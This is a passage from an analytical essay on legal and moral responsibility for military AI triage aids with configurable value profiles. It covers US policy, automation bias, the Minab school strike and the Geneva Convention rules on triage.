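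"Traceable" means that the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that others can audit its methods, data sources and design procedures. For a value-aligned aid, the auditable record should include who answered the questions, how many they answered and how the researchers scored the answers. A record of the final settings alone would not be enough, because two ways of scoring the same answers gave different profiles in Soar Technology's study.

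This principle requires less than the similarly named tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which no group can meet by dividing the understanding among its members. A group could satisfy the Pentagon's principle if its engineers understood the model, its researchers the profile and its commander the mission, even if nobody understood how the three fitted together.

Another principle, "equitable", commits the department to minimising *unintended* bias. This would clearly cover a language model that favoured friendly casualties without anyone intending it. But the wording does not rule out bias that a commander introduces deliberately, such as by entering 90 for "ingroup bias". Anyone who objected to that would have to rely on the law of war or the rules of engagement.

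### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, sets new policy on military and intelligence uses of AI. It requires the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to adopt AI faster and to ensure that the AI it adopts is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

Under the memorandum's "Accountability" clause, commanders and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes this broadly, as preserving clear lines of accountability under the chain of command. The clause itself is narrower. It makes commanders answer for not using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and for respecting civil liberties and the privacy of American citizens. It does not assign responsibility for a wounded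 enemy who dies because of an aid's advice, or for a civilian whom a weapon kills by mistake.

The ban on embedding "ideological bias" could conceivably affect value profiles, since a profile builds a person's values into a system, and a setting for moral desert is contestable. But the White House did not define ideological bias, and officials seem unlikely to have had triage priorities in mind.

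The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". A value profile is one way to do that, and the administration now treats steerability as a requirement for all national security AI. The definition does not cover who sets the objectives or whether they are good. The memorandum separately defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. A medic might be barely able to monitor or correct an aid, even if the office that writes its value profile can steer it closely.

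The president also gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July, and it is unclear whether the department has issued one since. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about possible changes because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the department was considering, and had received no reply when the article appeared.

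The future of the AI principles depends on the same update. NSPM-11 rescinds an AI memorandum from the Biden administration "and associated guidance". The principles predate that memorandum by more than four years, so the rescission does not obviously cover them. But NSPM-11 does not mention the principles, and it orders the department to align all its policies with the new one. The principles still apply to weapons as long as the 2023 directive is in force. A new directive could keep them, rewrite them or leave them out.

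### The Senate's draft law

Congress may put some of this into a statute, which the Pentagon could not change alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense policy bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft would also require the Pentagon to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

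The new phrase adds less than it seems to, because people bear responsibility after exercising judgment or control whether or not anyone designed a system to let them. The less conspicuous change from "allow" to "ensure" matters more. The directive requires weapons that allow people to exercise judgment, whereas the draft would require the department to ensure that its personnel exercise it. Giving a commander a clear settings screen would no longer be enough if the commander never opened it.

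The draft still doesn't define the judgment required, as NOTUS points out, but it does list features a system must have. Operators must be able to supervise it, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The system must also record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. For a weapon that acts on a profile, those records should presumably include the profile, the facts available to the weapon about each target and how it combined them. Investigators could then tell a mistaken fact from a bad setting. If a language model made the selection, the recorded "logic" might be only the model's own explanation, which may be unreliable.

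Some of this comes from Senator Mark Kelly's earlier bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which also calls for records of what the operator did. The committee would write the existing senior review into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected, although the Arms Control Association notes that the department has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The main provisions would probably do little for triage aids, because the draft, like the directive, ties them to the use of force.

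The bill has moved slowly. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212, Williams reported in July (*House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). On 14 July, a Senate vote to move towards debate failed, with 50 in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House's text with the Senate committee's (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

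Some indirect evidence suggests that Congress had not finished the legislation by the end of November. The Senate draft would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, on 30 November, the officials setting up such a command were still planning for the possibility that legislation would not come, though they may have had other legislation in mind. None of these provisions binds the Pentagon until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

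### The official answer

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of "any AI tool". That phrase would include a triage aid, which the directive does not cover.

The same official said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop. This is true only in the loose sense that an operator activates an autonomous weapon. By definition, the weapon can then select and engage targets without an operator. If the official meant that a person approves each target, the official made the same mistake as Colonel Pelini.

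The statement rules out blaming the machine, which some participants in Kneer and Christen's experiment were willing to do. It also leaves out the developer and the profile source. But "the chain of command" runs from the operator's immediate superior to the president, and it may include both the officer who approved a profile and the officer who sent the aid into the field. If the enemy fighter dies because of a setting the medic never saw, the medic and all of those officers could be held responsible under the statement, which doesn't specify how much responsibility each should bear.

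## The operator who accepts the recommendation

The medic who treated the friendly soldier first is the easiest person to blame for the enemy fighter's death, because the medic was there and made the last human decision. But people accept recommendations under very different conditions. A surgeon may read the aid's reasons and agree with them, while a young medic under fire may just tap the top name on the screen.

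### What an operator has to know and be able to do

How much knowledge and control an operator has depends on how the aid presents its advice and on the orders that come with it.

The medic has to know what the profile favours. A plain warning that it sometimes ranks friendly soldiers above worse-wounded enemies would be more useful than the profile's name, which doesn't show this, or its numbers, which may not.

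The medic also needs the reasons for the particular recommendation. If the aid wrongly rated the fighter's wounds as moderate and the screen shows that rating, a medic kneeling beside him can see the mistake. If the screen shows only a ranking, the medic can't tell whether a ranking that looks wrong comes from an incorrect fact or from a setting the medic would object to.

An operator needs time to check a recommendation. The legal scholar Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), cites a +972 Magazine report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as targets. One source told the magazine of spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. A person approved every strike, but this check could catch only one kind of mistake. Witnesses at a congressional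 hearing in September 2026 similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

Finally, the medic has to be free to refuse the recommendation. An override button does little to protect that freedom if the unit demands a written explanation for every refusal but none for an acceptance.

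An operator who didn't meet one of these conditions is excused only if they couldn't have met it. A medic whose commander withheld the profile has a good excuse for not reading it, but one who had a free hour and didn't bother does not. Missing one condition also doesn't excuse every mistake. Nobody can expect a medic with ten seconds to question the weight on affiliation, but that medic can still notice that a casualty has stopped breathing.

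### Whether people delegate to an aid that shares their values

McVay and colleagues tested DARPA's hypothesis about delegation with military medical staff from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. They recruited 75 people, 52 of them combat medics, and their main results cover 64 of the 75.

The team first measured how much each participant's priorities depended on four factors: a patient's moral responsibility for the situation, whether the patient belonged to the participant's own unit, the participant's own safety, and finding further casualties instead of staying with current ones. The team then picked the AI targets most and least like that participant. Participants saw decisions by an AI set to each target and by a baseline AI with no target, and rated their trust in each AI.

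Trust rose with alignment, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22 when the team used a single attribute and 0.23 when it used several. Squaring either correlation gives about 0.05, which means alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

The delegation results, including the 85% preference for the aligned AI over the baseline, look stronger. Participants were also more likely to pick the aligned AI when it resembled them more closely. Each one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance to about 73%.

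This is decent support for the hypothesis. It comes from the right sort of participants and is more consistent than Soar Technology's earlier results. But the participants had to choose between two AIs, so the results can't show that any of them would have delegated to either if they could have kept the decision themselves.

The finding is also slightly uncomfortable, because one of the four attributes was favouring one's own unit. A medic who does this would presumably tend to prefer an aid that does it too. In 2025, DARPA told small businesses that a key criterion for judging their proposals was whether their way of modelling people predicted trust. Research that selects attributes by whether they predict trust will identify what makes people willing to hand over a decision, and a shared prejudice might make them just as willing as a shared virtue.

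### Whether agreement reduces scrutiny

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own information should raise doubts. An aid that agrees with its operator could make the problem worse. The operator may check the advice less carefully, since people seldom question a conclusion they have already reached. Even careful checking may catch fewer errors, because the operator and the aid are prone to the same mistakes.

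Invented numbers can illustrate the second effect. Suppose a medic working alone would wrongly put a friendly soldier ahead of a worse-wounded enemy in 10 cases out of 100, and the aid makes the same error equally often. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, they overlap in about one case, and an attentive medic could catch the aid's other nine errors. If the developer modelled the aid on this medic, the two sets may be identical, in which case even an attentive medic would catch none of the aid's errors.

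This applies to errors that come from the medic's values. A medic who looks can still spot a misjudged wound. Experiments would need to test whether medics look less carefully when the aid shares their values. Smith and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations raised trust most among people who already agreed with the AI. That is consistent with less careful checking, but people can trust an aid more and still check it. McVay and colleagues did not report how often participants missed errors, and by DARPA's definition a difficult decision has no right answer that participants could have missed. Participants also trusted the AIs differently after seeing the AIs' decisions, so they were paying at least some attention to the content.

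In the largest relevant experiment, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Participants could change their answers after seeing advice from a human or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, participants' overconfidence and descriptions of the aid as highly competent also affected the results.

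That pattern is discouraging for an army that plans to give medics a short course on a new aid, though the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through training. The participants were members of the public, and each identification had a correct answer because the aircraft was either friendly or hostile. The experiment is good evidence that automation bias occurs in military tasks, but it did not test whether shared values make that bias worse.

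Researchers could test whether matching an aid to a medic's values reduces scrutiny by giving some medics an aid set to their own profile and others an aid set to a stranger's. Both groups would see a casualty whose wound had been underestimated, and the researchers would count how many medics in each group noticed. Without such a test, the claim is plausible but unproven. If it is true, an armed force that chooses profiles its operators find agreeable will weaken the human check it relies on. Showing the medic what another reasonable profile would recommend might help. McVay and colleagues list a similar idea as future research, software that helps people understand the trade-offs between courses of action.

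### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who gets the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming the person protects the system's reputation. Bo quotes Elish on aviation, where automated systems took over more and more of the flying but pilots remained responsible. After some accidents, the nearest human operators got the blame for the shortcomings of supposedly foolproof technology.

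An operator can make a real mistake and still be in a crumple zone. Bo cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's idea of a "forced error", a mistake that a person does make but that earlier decisions in the system made inevitable. If an army gives thousands of medics a ranking without reasons and ten seconds to act on it, some of them will accept a bad recommendation, and which ones do is largely a matter of luck.

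One reply is that accepting a recommendation is itself a choice. The medic, not the aid, treated the patient, and could have gone to the other one. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives an example from Afghanistan in 2009 that involved no AI. Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers that had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts, the platoon's snipers and its machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so Ramos gave permission to fire. The platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

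Ramos was still responsible for that decision despite the bad information, and an operator is still responsible for a decision based on an aid's bad advice. But Ramos had the authority to hold fire and knew the soldiers who were supplying much of the information. A medic facing an unexplained ranking has a much poorer choice, roughly between trusting the aid and guessing. Accepting responsibility is also different from deserving blame, and it isn't obvious that a more careful officer would have decided differently from Ramos. It is fair to ask the medic to account for their choice and to blame them for ignoring something in plain view, but not to blame them for a weight on affiliation that they had no way to discover.

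### What criminal law asks

Criminal courts look at a person's state of mind as well as their conduct. A person acts with intent if they mean to cause a result, and with knowledge if they are practically certain it will happen. They are reckless if they are aware of a serious and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. They are negligent if they should have noticed the risk but didn't. According to Bo, war crimes in the conduct of hostilities, such as attacking civilians, require direct intent, which few operators of a faulty system will have.

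In a 2023 article, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued that gaps in accountability are not a special problem for autonomous weapons. If a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians, the soldier who fired it without suspecting a fault has committed no crime. The same is true of a soldier who honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank. Heller considers the gap a concern only if it is larger for autonomous weapons than for human soldiers, and he expects it to be smaller because the weapons would misidentify fewer targets.

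In a 2025 reply, Bo grants that the gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. Many people contribute to an attack, and afterwards each can say that they relied on somebody else, so the word "mistake" may hide failures that better procedures would have prevented. Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and human and machine errors contribute to each other.

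Bo expects criminal cases to concern failures to supervise or intervene as machines do more of the work and people supervise them. The mental element is likely to shift from intent towards knowledge and risk, so courts would ask whether the accused could foresee and understand the danger. Bo also sees a risk that courts will wrongly hold operators responsible, much as happened to the pilots. At the time of writing, Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

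Heller is right that an honest mistake shouldn't become a crime just because someone wants a person to prosecute. But Bo has the better view of which mistakes are innocent. An operator who approves an aid's advice without reading it, knowing that the aid often departs from its settings, is more to blame than a soldier whose reliable missile malfunctions.

The medic in the two-casualty case attacked nobody, so different rules apply. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. If the screen shows that the friendly soldier ranks first because of affiliation, a medic who follows the ranking knows the fact that makes the choice unlawful, whereas a medic who sees only the ranking does not. One who has heard that the profile favours its own side and avoids looking may be reckless. Clear explanations therefore give operators more control but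 also expose them to more legal risk, which gives some operators a perverse incentive not to see them.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

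The strike is not known to have involved a value profile. It is relevant as a recent, closely examined case of people approving a target whose selection relied on databases and software.

The school building shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base and had been part of the base until it was converted more than a decade earlier. US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to sources briefed on the military's preliminary findings (CNN, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). An official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people developing targets did not know.

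There were also warnings that much of the intelligence was old, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency", sources told Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). These accounts come from anonymous officials. By mid-September, the administration had neither directly accepted responsibility nor released its findings.

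Less is known about the part AI played. Senior officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence and supports decisions, to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude, the language model connected to Maven, does. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. The Air Force Times says it ranks targets semi-autonomously and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Neither account shows what, if anything, Claude did with the school.

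After a deadly strike on a school in Iran, US investigators considered whether AI models or other software were to blame, The New York Times reported. Sources who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite images. The targeted compound had probably been on a list of fixed targets the military had built up over decades. The technology scholar Kevin Baker also blamed people for failing to update a database, but he held the officials behind Maven responsible for a system fast enough to make that failure deadly. Baker believes the old information led Maven to target the school, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Maven's role is disputed, because Albergotti's sources describe a mostly human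 process.

Other critics focused on the checks that should have caught the error. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that an image is only the start of verifying a target and called the strike a failure of fundamental doctrine. Human Rights Watch concluded in *Iran* (2026) that using old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Amnesty International USA criticised Anthropic's chief executive for being quick to shift blame to an unnamed "human" who made the final decisions, while admitting that he did not know whether the company's software had helped to select targets.

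In September, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding. The mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and found that the United States had acted recklessly (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). Recklessness is the kind of risk-based standard Bo expected, but the mission applied it to a state, not to an individual operator.

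The crumple zone only partly fits this case. Many critics first suspected the AI, and later accounts focused on analysts, commanders and the officials behind Maven. None of these accounts blames the crew that launched the missile, who may have had little more than a set of coordinates. If the reports are right, the senior commanders who bypassed the alerts were in a different position, because they had been warned and had the authority to wait.

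## The authority that sets the profile, and the state behind it

A configuring authority, not the medic, decided how much affiliation should count. It approved that weight before the medic reached the two casualties, probably with time to think. The authority may be one commander, a medical staff or a committee, and its members never saw either patient. They can answer for the rule and the rankings it would foreseeably produce, though not for the choice at the bedside in the way the medic can.

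The authority is responsible for its decisions about which considerations count and how strongly, what kinds of case the profile suits, and whether to try it on realistic cases first. It is also responsible for any pattern that a few trial cases would have revealed. It is not responsible in the same way when the aid misjudges a wound, unless it had reason to think that the aid often did so.

Himmelreich limits his argument about commanders to cases where an officer can choose whether to deploy a weapon and only deploying it risks harm. In triage, some patients will die even if the authority withholds the aid, because medics will still have to leave people waiting. So the authority has to justify how this profile changed the risk, and for whom, compared with a different profile or no aid.

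### Rules of engagement and standing orders

Armed forces have long decided in advance how troops should act when no one is there to supervise them. Rules of engagement set out when and how troops may use force, and standing orders tell them what to do in a given situation. Filler argues that as machines become too fast for people to interrupt, responsibility moves "upstream" into the design of such rules and the decision to authorise a system. A commander who sets the limits and sends a machine to act within them remains responsible for the task.

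A value profile is also a decision in advance, but it leaves less for the person on the spot to decide.

| Instrument | What it fixes in advance | What it leaves to the person on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of engagement, such as "fire only on people who show hostile intent" | The conditions for using force | Whether this person shows hostile intent, and whether to fire at all |
| Standing order, such as "evacuate chest wounds before limb wounds" | The response to one type of case | Whether this is such a case, and whether something unusual makes the order unsuitable |
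| Value profile, such as "urgency 0.6, affiliation 0.4" | How much each consideration counts in every case | With a recommending aid, whether to accept the result; with a delegated system, nothing |

A soldier with permission to fire can still decide not to, but a profile produces a ranking every time. Soldiers can also read a rule or an order and object to it. A written order to treat friendly soldiers first would make many medics uneasy, and some would refuse it, but they may never see the same policy when it is expressed as a weight of 0.4. Since medics then lose the chance to object, whoever signs the profile has a stronger duty to check it for policies they might have objected to.

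Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law but never looser. A profile needs checking against both. In the test by Adams and colleagues, the rules of engagement required neutral treatment, but the code that picked the patient did not use them.

The profile might also come from an ally. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes an officer who has ninety seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's AI model. The officer asks a legal adviser whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. Australia's published doctrine does not settle this, so the article suggests questions for the adviser, including whether Australia's own rules of engagement permit the strike regardless of which standard the tool reflects. An authority that adopts an ally's triage profile has much more time to decide, and should also ask whether its own rules permit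 what the tool recommends.

The article also proposes that lawyers review a decision aid again when the supplier retrains or replaces the underlying model. Another review is especially warranted when the aid uses a profile, because two models can follow the same settings quite differently.

### When a profile is unlawful from the start

*Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025), a legal concept paper from Harvard, points out that no rule of international law deals expressly with AI in war. Lawyers have to apply the existing rules, and the one on triage is fairly clear. Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which binds the United States, only "urgent medical reasons" justify priority in the order of treatment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states explicitly that nationality is not a valid reason for priority.

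The Convention mainly protects members of armed forces and certain militias, so the enemy fighter might conceivably fall outside it. The fighter would still be covered by a rule of customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. This rule forbids any distinction among the wounded on non-medical grounds.

Neither rule requires medics always to treat the worst wounded first. According to the Centre for Military Ethics, staff treat casualties in order of severity in a major incident, but in a mass-casualty incident they prioritise those who can benefit from simple interventions. If the enemy fighter was beyond help, or the friendly soldier would have bled to death without a tourniquet, the medic could lawfully have gone to the soldier first. Ranking the soldier first therefore doesn't prove a breach by itself, but counting affiliation as a reason for that ranking is a breach.

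This is why a profile can be unlawful before anyone uses it. Suppose the authority sets affiliation at 0.2, which is too low to change the order of these two casualties. In the simplified calculation, the friendly soldier would still come first whenever the enemy's lead in urgency was smaller than 0.25. The profile ranks these two casualties correctly, but it directs medics to count affiliation, which the law excludes. A lawyer could reject it by reading the settings, without running any tests. The settings don't breach the law until someone acts on them, but approving them for use tells medics to do so.

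Some military writers would instead treat first the soldiers who can soon return to the fight. A paper from the Simons Center (2026), which publishes work on military ethics, calls this "situational triage". The paper concedes that the practice appears to conflict with humanitarian law, but justifies it under the wartime "rule of salvage" and calls the international rules contradictory. DARPA starts from a similar tradition in its founding document for In the Moment, which uses a military surgery course's definition of triage as sorting casualties by the tactical situation, the mission and the available resources.

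Article 12 has no exception for the needs of the mission. The salvage argument is strongest when every patient belongs to the same army and has some stake in its success. An enemy fighter has no such stake and will never return to duty for the army treating him, so a "return to duty" setting would count against him every time without mentioning affiliation. A legal reviewer who looked only for suspicious labels would miss this effect.

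### The attributes in DARPA's program

Several attributes that In the Moment researchers have studied conflict with Article 12 at one end of their range. McVay and colleagues define affiliation focus, merit focus, personal safety and search or stay, and Hu and colleagues define the others.

| Attribute | What the setting favours | Position under Article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation focus, high | Patients with closer ties to the medic's own military unit | Conflicts |
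| Merit focus or moral desert, high | Patients who are less to blame, or who have behaved better | Conflicts |
| Fairness, low | The medic's own group, friends and people of high status | Conflicts |
| Utilitarianism, low | Whatever personal feelings or loyalties suggest | Can conflict |
| Continuing care, high | The current patient over a new one | Can conflict if the new patient's need is more urgent |
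| Personal safety; search or stay | The medic's own safety; looking for more casualties | Mostly outside the rule, which concerns priority among patients |

A medic whose unit has just been ambushed may well hold the wounded attacker responsible. A high merit focus setting would then rank the attacker and a wounded comrade much as affiliation does.

The safe end of the scale also differs between values, so a commander can't assume it is always "high". High fairness is close to what Article 12 requires, while for low fairness Hu and colleagues told the model to favour patients from its own group and said its reasoning "should reflect your prejudices". For moral desert, though, the low setting lets the model decide by medical urgency.

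Researchers have a good reason to use such instructions. They can't show that a model follows a setting without testing both ends, or find out whether medics favour their own unit without asking them. None of this affects a real patient, but difficulties start if the same settings are used in the field.

DARPA made some provision for legal problems. The founding document calls for "DevEthOps", which means testing the legal, moral and ethical implications of design choices during development, and DARPA (2023) said that specialists in these questions would advise throughout. Hu and colleagues and the developers of *ALIGN* both kept a log of their design decisions, but neither their papers nor the evaluation team's slides describe any check of the settings against the law of war. Hu and colleagues warn that malicious people could use similar methods for harmful ends, but an unlawful triage setting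 seems more likely to come from a decent commander who badly wants to save the unit's own soldiers.

Even where a choice between patients has no right answer, the law forbids choosing for certain reasons. An armed force that uses a triage aid should probably make fairness a fixed condition of its use rather than offer it as a setting.

### Command responsibility

If the authority did approve an unlawful profile, the best-known legal route to a senior officer is command responsibility. This doctrine holds superiors criminally responsible for crimes that they failed to stop. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions set out the duties behind it, and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court contains a version of its own. The United States has joined neither treaty, but the doctrine is also part of customary law. It has three main elements:

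- A subordinate committed a crime, and the superior had effective control over that subordinate, meaning the practical power to prevent or punish the crime.
- The superior knew that the subordinate was committing the crime or about to, or should have known. The exact test for "should have known" varies between treaties and courts.
- The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent the crime or to punish it.

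Command responsibility fits machines poorly, because a machine has no intent and so can't commit the crime that the doctrine requires. Nobody can punish it afterwards or refer it to a court. A commander might learn from testing that it is about to do harm, but that is knowledge of a defect, like knowing that a truck has bad brakes. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), accepts that effective control over subordinates hardly applies to weapons that operate independently. Yet he recommends the doctrine for commanders who should have known that a system was likely to commit violations. That may be a sensible rule for the future, but it treats the weapon as if it were a soldier, and a court would need some authority for doing so.

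Usually there is also a human subordinate. Bo notes that many states are combining people with AI rather than only fielding stand-alone automated weapons. In the two-casualty case, the subordinate is the medic. A medic who knew that affiliation had decided the ranking and followed it anyway may have committed an offence, and a superior who knew and did nothing may be responsible too.

A medic who saw only a name on a screen has probably committed no crime, so there is no crime for the superior to be responsible for. Hiding the profile better therefore weakens the doctrine, which is a bad result. The doctrine also does not cover a staff office that writes profiles for the whole army but commands no medics.

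### Ordering and planning

The law on ordering suits the case better, because it is based on what the senior person did. Under the Rome Statute, someone who orders a crime is responsible if the crime occurs or is attempted. The First Geneva Convention requires states to punish people who order its most serious breaches. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda could also convict people for planning a crime, which would cover a staff officer who designed the profile but had no power to command its use.

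Two rulings against the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić show why this helps. In 2000, the Yugoslavia tribunal said that an order need not pass directly to the person who carries it out, and that the commander's state of mind matters, not the subordinate's. In 2004, the appeal judges overturned most of his convictions and held that, to be liable, someone giving an order must at least be aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime will result.

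On this approach, the medic's ignorance does not necessarily protect the authority. An officer who gives affiliation a high weight and directs medics to follow the aid knows that some wounded enemies will wait because they are enemies. If the system acts without a medic, no person receives the order. The officer then looks more like someone who has set a trap, and a prosecutor could argue that the officer committed the crime directly by using the aid.

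A breach of Article 12 is not automatically a war crime. The Convention's list of grave breaches includes wilful killing and wilfully causing serious injury to health, and either would be hard to prove when nobody knows whether the fighter would have lived. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the profile regularly left treatable enemies to die.

Liability for ordering also does not cover an officer who signed the profile without reading it and did not know what it would do. That officer may have failed to take the care that the Pentagon's AI principles require of its personnel. In the United States, the more likely charge is dereliction of duty, which includes neglect under military law but is a much less serious offence than a war crime.

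### Accepting the blame in advance

Some philosophers would have a senior person agree in advance to take the blame, so that nobody has to search for fault after something goes wrong. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's view that it is unfair to blame a fully autonomous robot or its programmers. They propose a "blank check", in which a general or a president accepts blame and punishment for whatever the robots do, as a condition of holding office.

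Champagne and Tonkens argue that the link between the person and the harm need not be causal. People connect a word to an object by agreement, and they could connect an officer to a robot's acts in the same way. Picking someone to blame afterwards would be scapegoating, but the officer's informed consent beforehand makes the arrangement fair. They compare the officer to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for the crew's misconduct as part of the job. The officer would also get the credit when the robots behaved well. They argue that the robots should not be used in war if nobody is willing to accept this responsibility.

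The proposal has practical advantages. Everyone would know in advance whom to hold to account, and generals would want to see a robot's test results if they could go to prison for what it did.

But accepting blame does not make a person blameworthy. Someone who volunteers to take the blame for a stranger's theft has not become a thief. If the general chose and tested the robots carefully, the general is not at fault, and signing does not change that. If the general was careless, blame is appropriate even without the signature. Criminal punishment raises the same problem because a conviction condemns the person as well as imposing a penalty. Legal systems do sometimes convict people without proof of fault, but mostly for minor regulatory offences that carry little stigma, unlike a massacre of surrendering soldiers.

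The example of the ship's captain supports a more modest arrangement. Filler uses a similar example, in which a US Navy captain loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. Filler explains that leaders lose their posts when they fail to build organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision. The captain loses her command for this failing of her own, which is different from being guilty of the collision.

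A person can agree to take on a duty to answer for what happens. A commander can promise to explain what happened, apologise to the family, see that an investigation takes place and resign if it finds serious failures. Promises often create obligations of this kind. The enemy fighter's relatives might get more from such a promise than from the punishment of a general who had done nothing wrong.

A value profile makes the blank check less necessary. Champagne and Tonkens apply it only to robots that choose their own ends, and exclude machines for which someone is already responsible because they contributed to the program or switched the device on. An authority that sets a weight on affiliation has contributed to the program, so it is responsible for that weight without any special agreement.

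Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI brings an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. That seems closer to the truth here, since the authority, the officer who fielded the aid and perhaps the medic all bear some responsibility. A blank check could even do harm if it let the others treat one signature as settling the matter.

### The state

A state can be responsible when no individual is at fault. The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces counts as its own, even if a soldier exceeds or disobeys orders. The rules do not generally require intent or negligence, although a particular obligation may.

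If medics follow a profile that gives weight to affiliation, and neither they nor the authority understood what that weight would do, there may be nobody to prosecute. The state has still breached Article 12. It must stop using the profile and make reparation, which can include compensation.

If, however, the profile was lawful and the aid underestimated the fighter's wounds despite careful testing, there was probably no breach, because the medic acted on medical reasons as they appeared at the time. State responsibility helps when knowledge is scattered among officials, but it does not cover every honest mistake.

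The Lieber Institute article suggests that a system's unpredictable acts are difficult to attribute to a state. This seems overstated when the state's own forces chose and used the system. The article is more persuasive about remedies. Victims who sue often face state immunity, and the evidence they need may be classified. In 2012, the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italian courts hear claims over Nazi war crimes. A claim between states avoids the immunity problem, but it belongs to the fighter's government, not his family, and a government at war may have other priorities.

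The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" as a remedy. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, and some torts need no proof of fault, particularly when the activity is dangerous. In a 2016 article on autonomous weapons, Crootof argued that these weapons could seriously violate humanitarian law without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that states should be liable for those violations. Crootof went further in a 2022 article, proposing that states pay for harm they cause to civilians in armed conflict even when the attack was lawful, much as a company may have to pay for damage from blasting even if it worked carefully.

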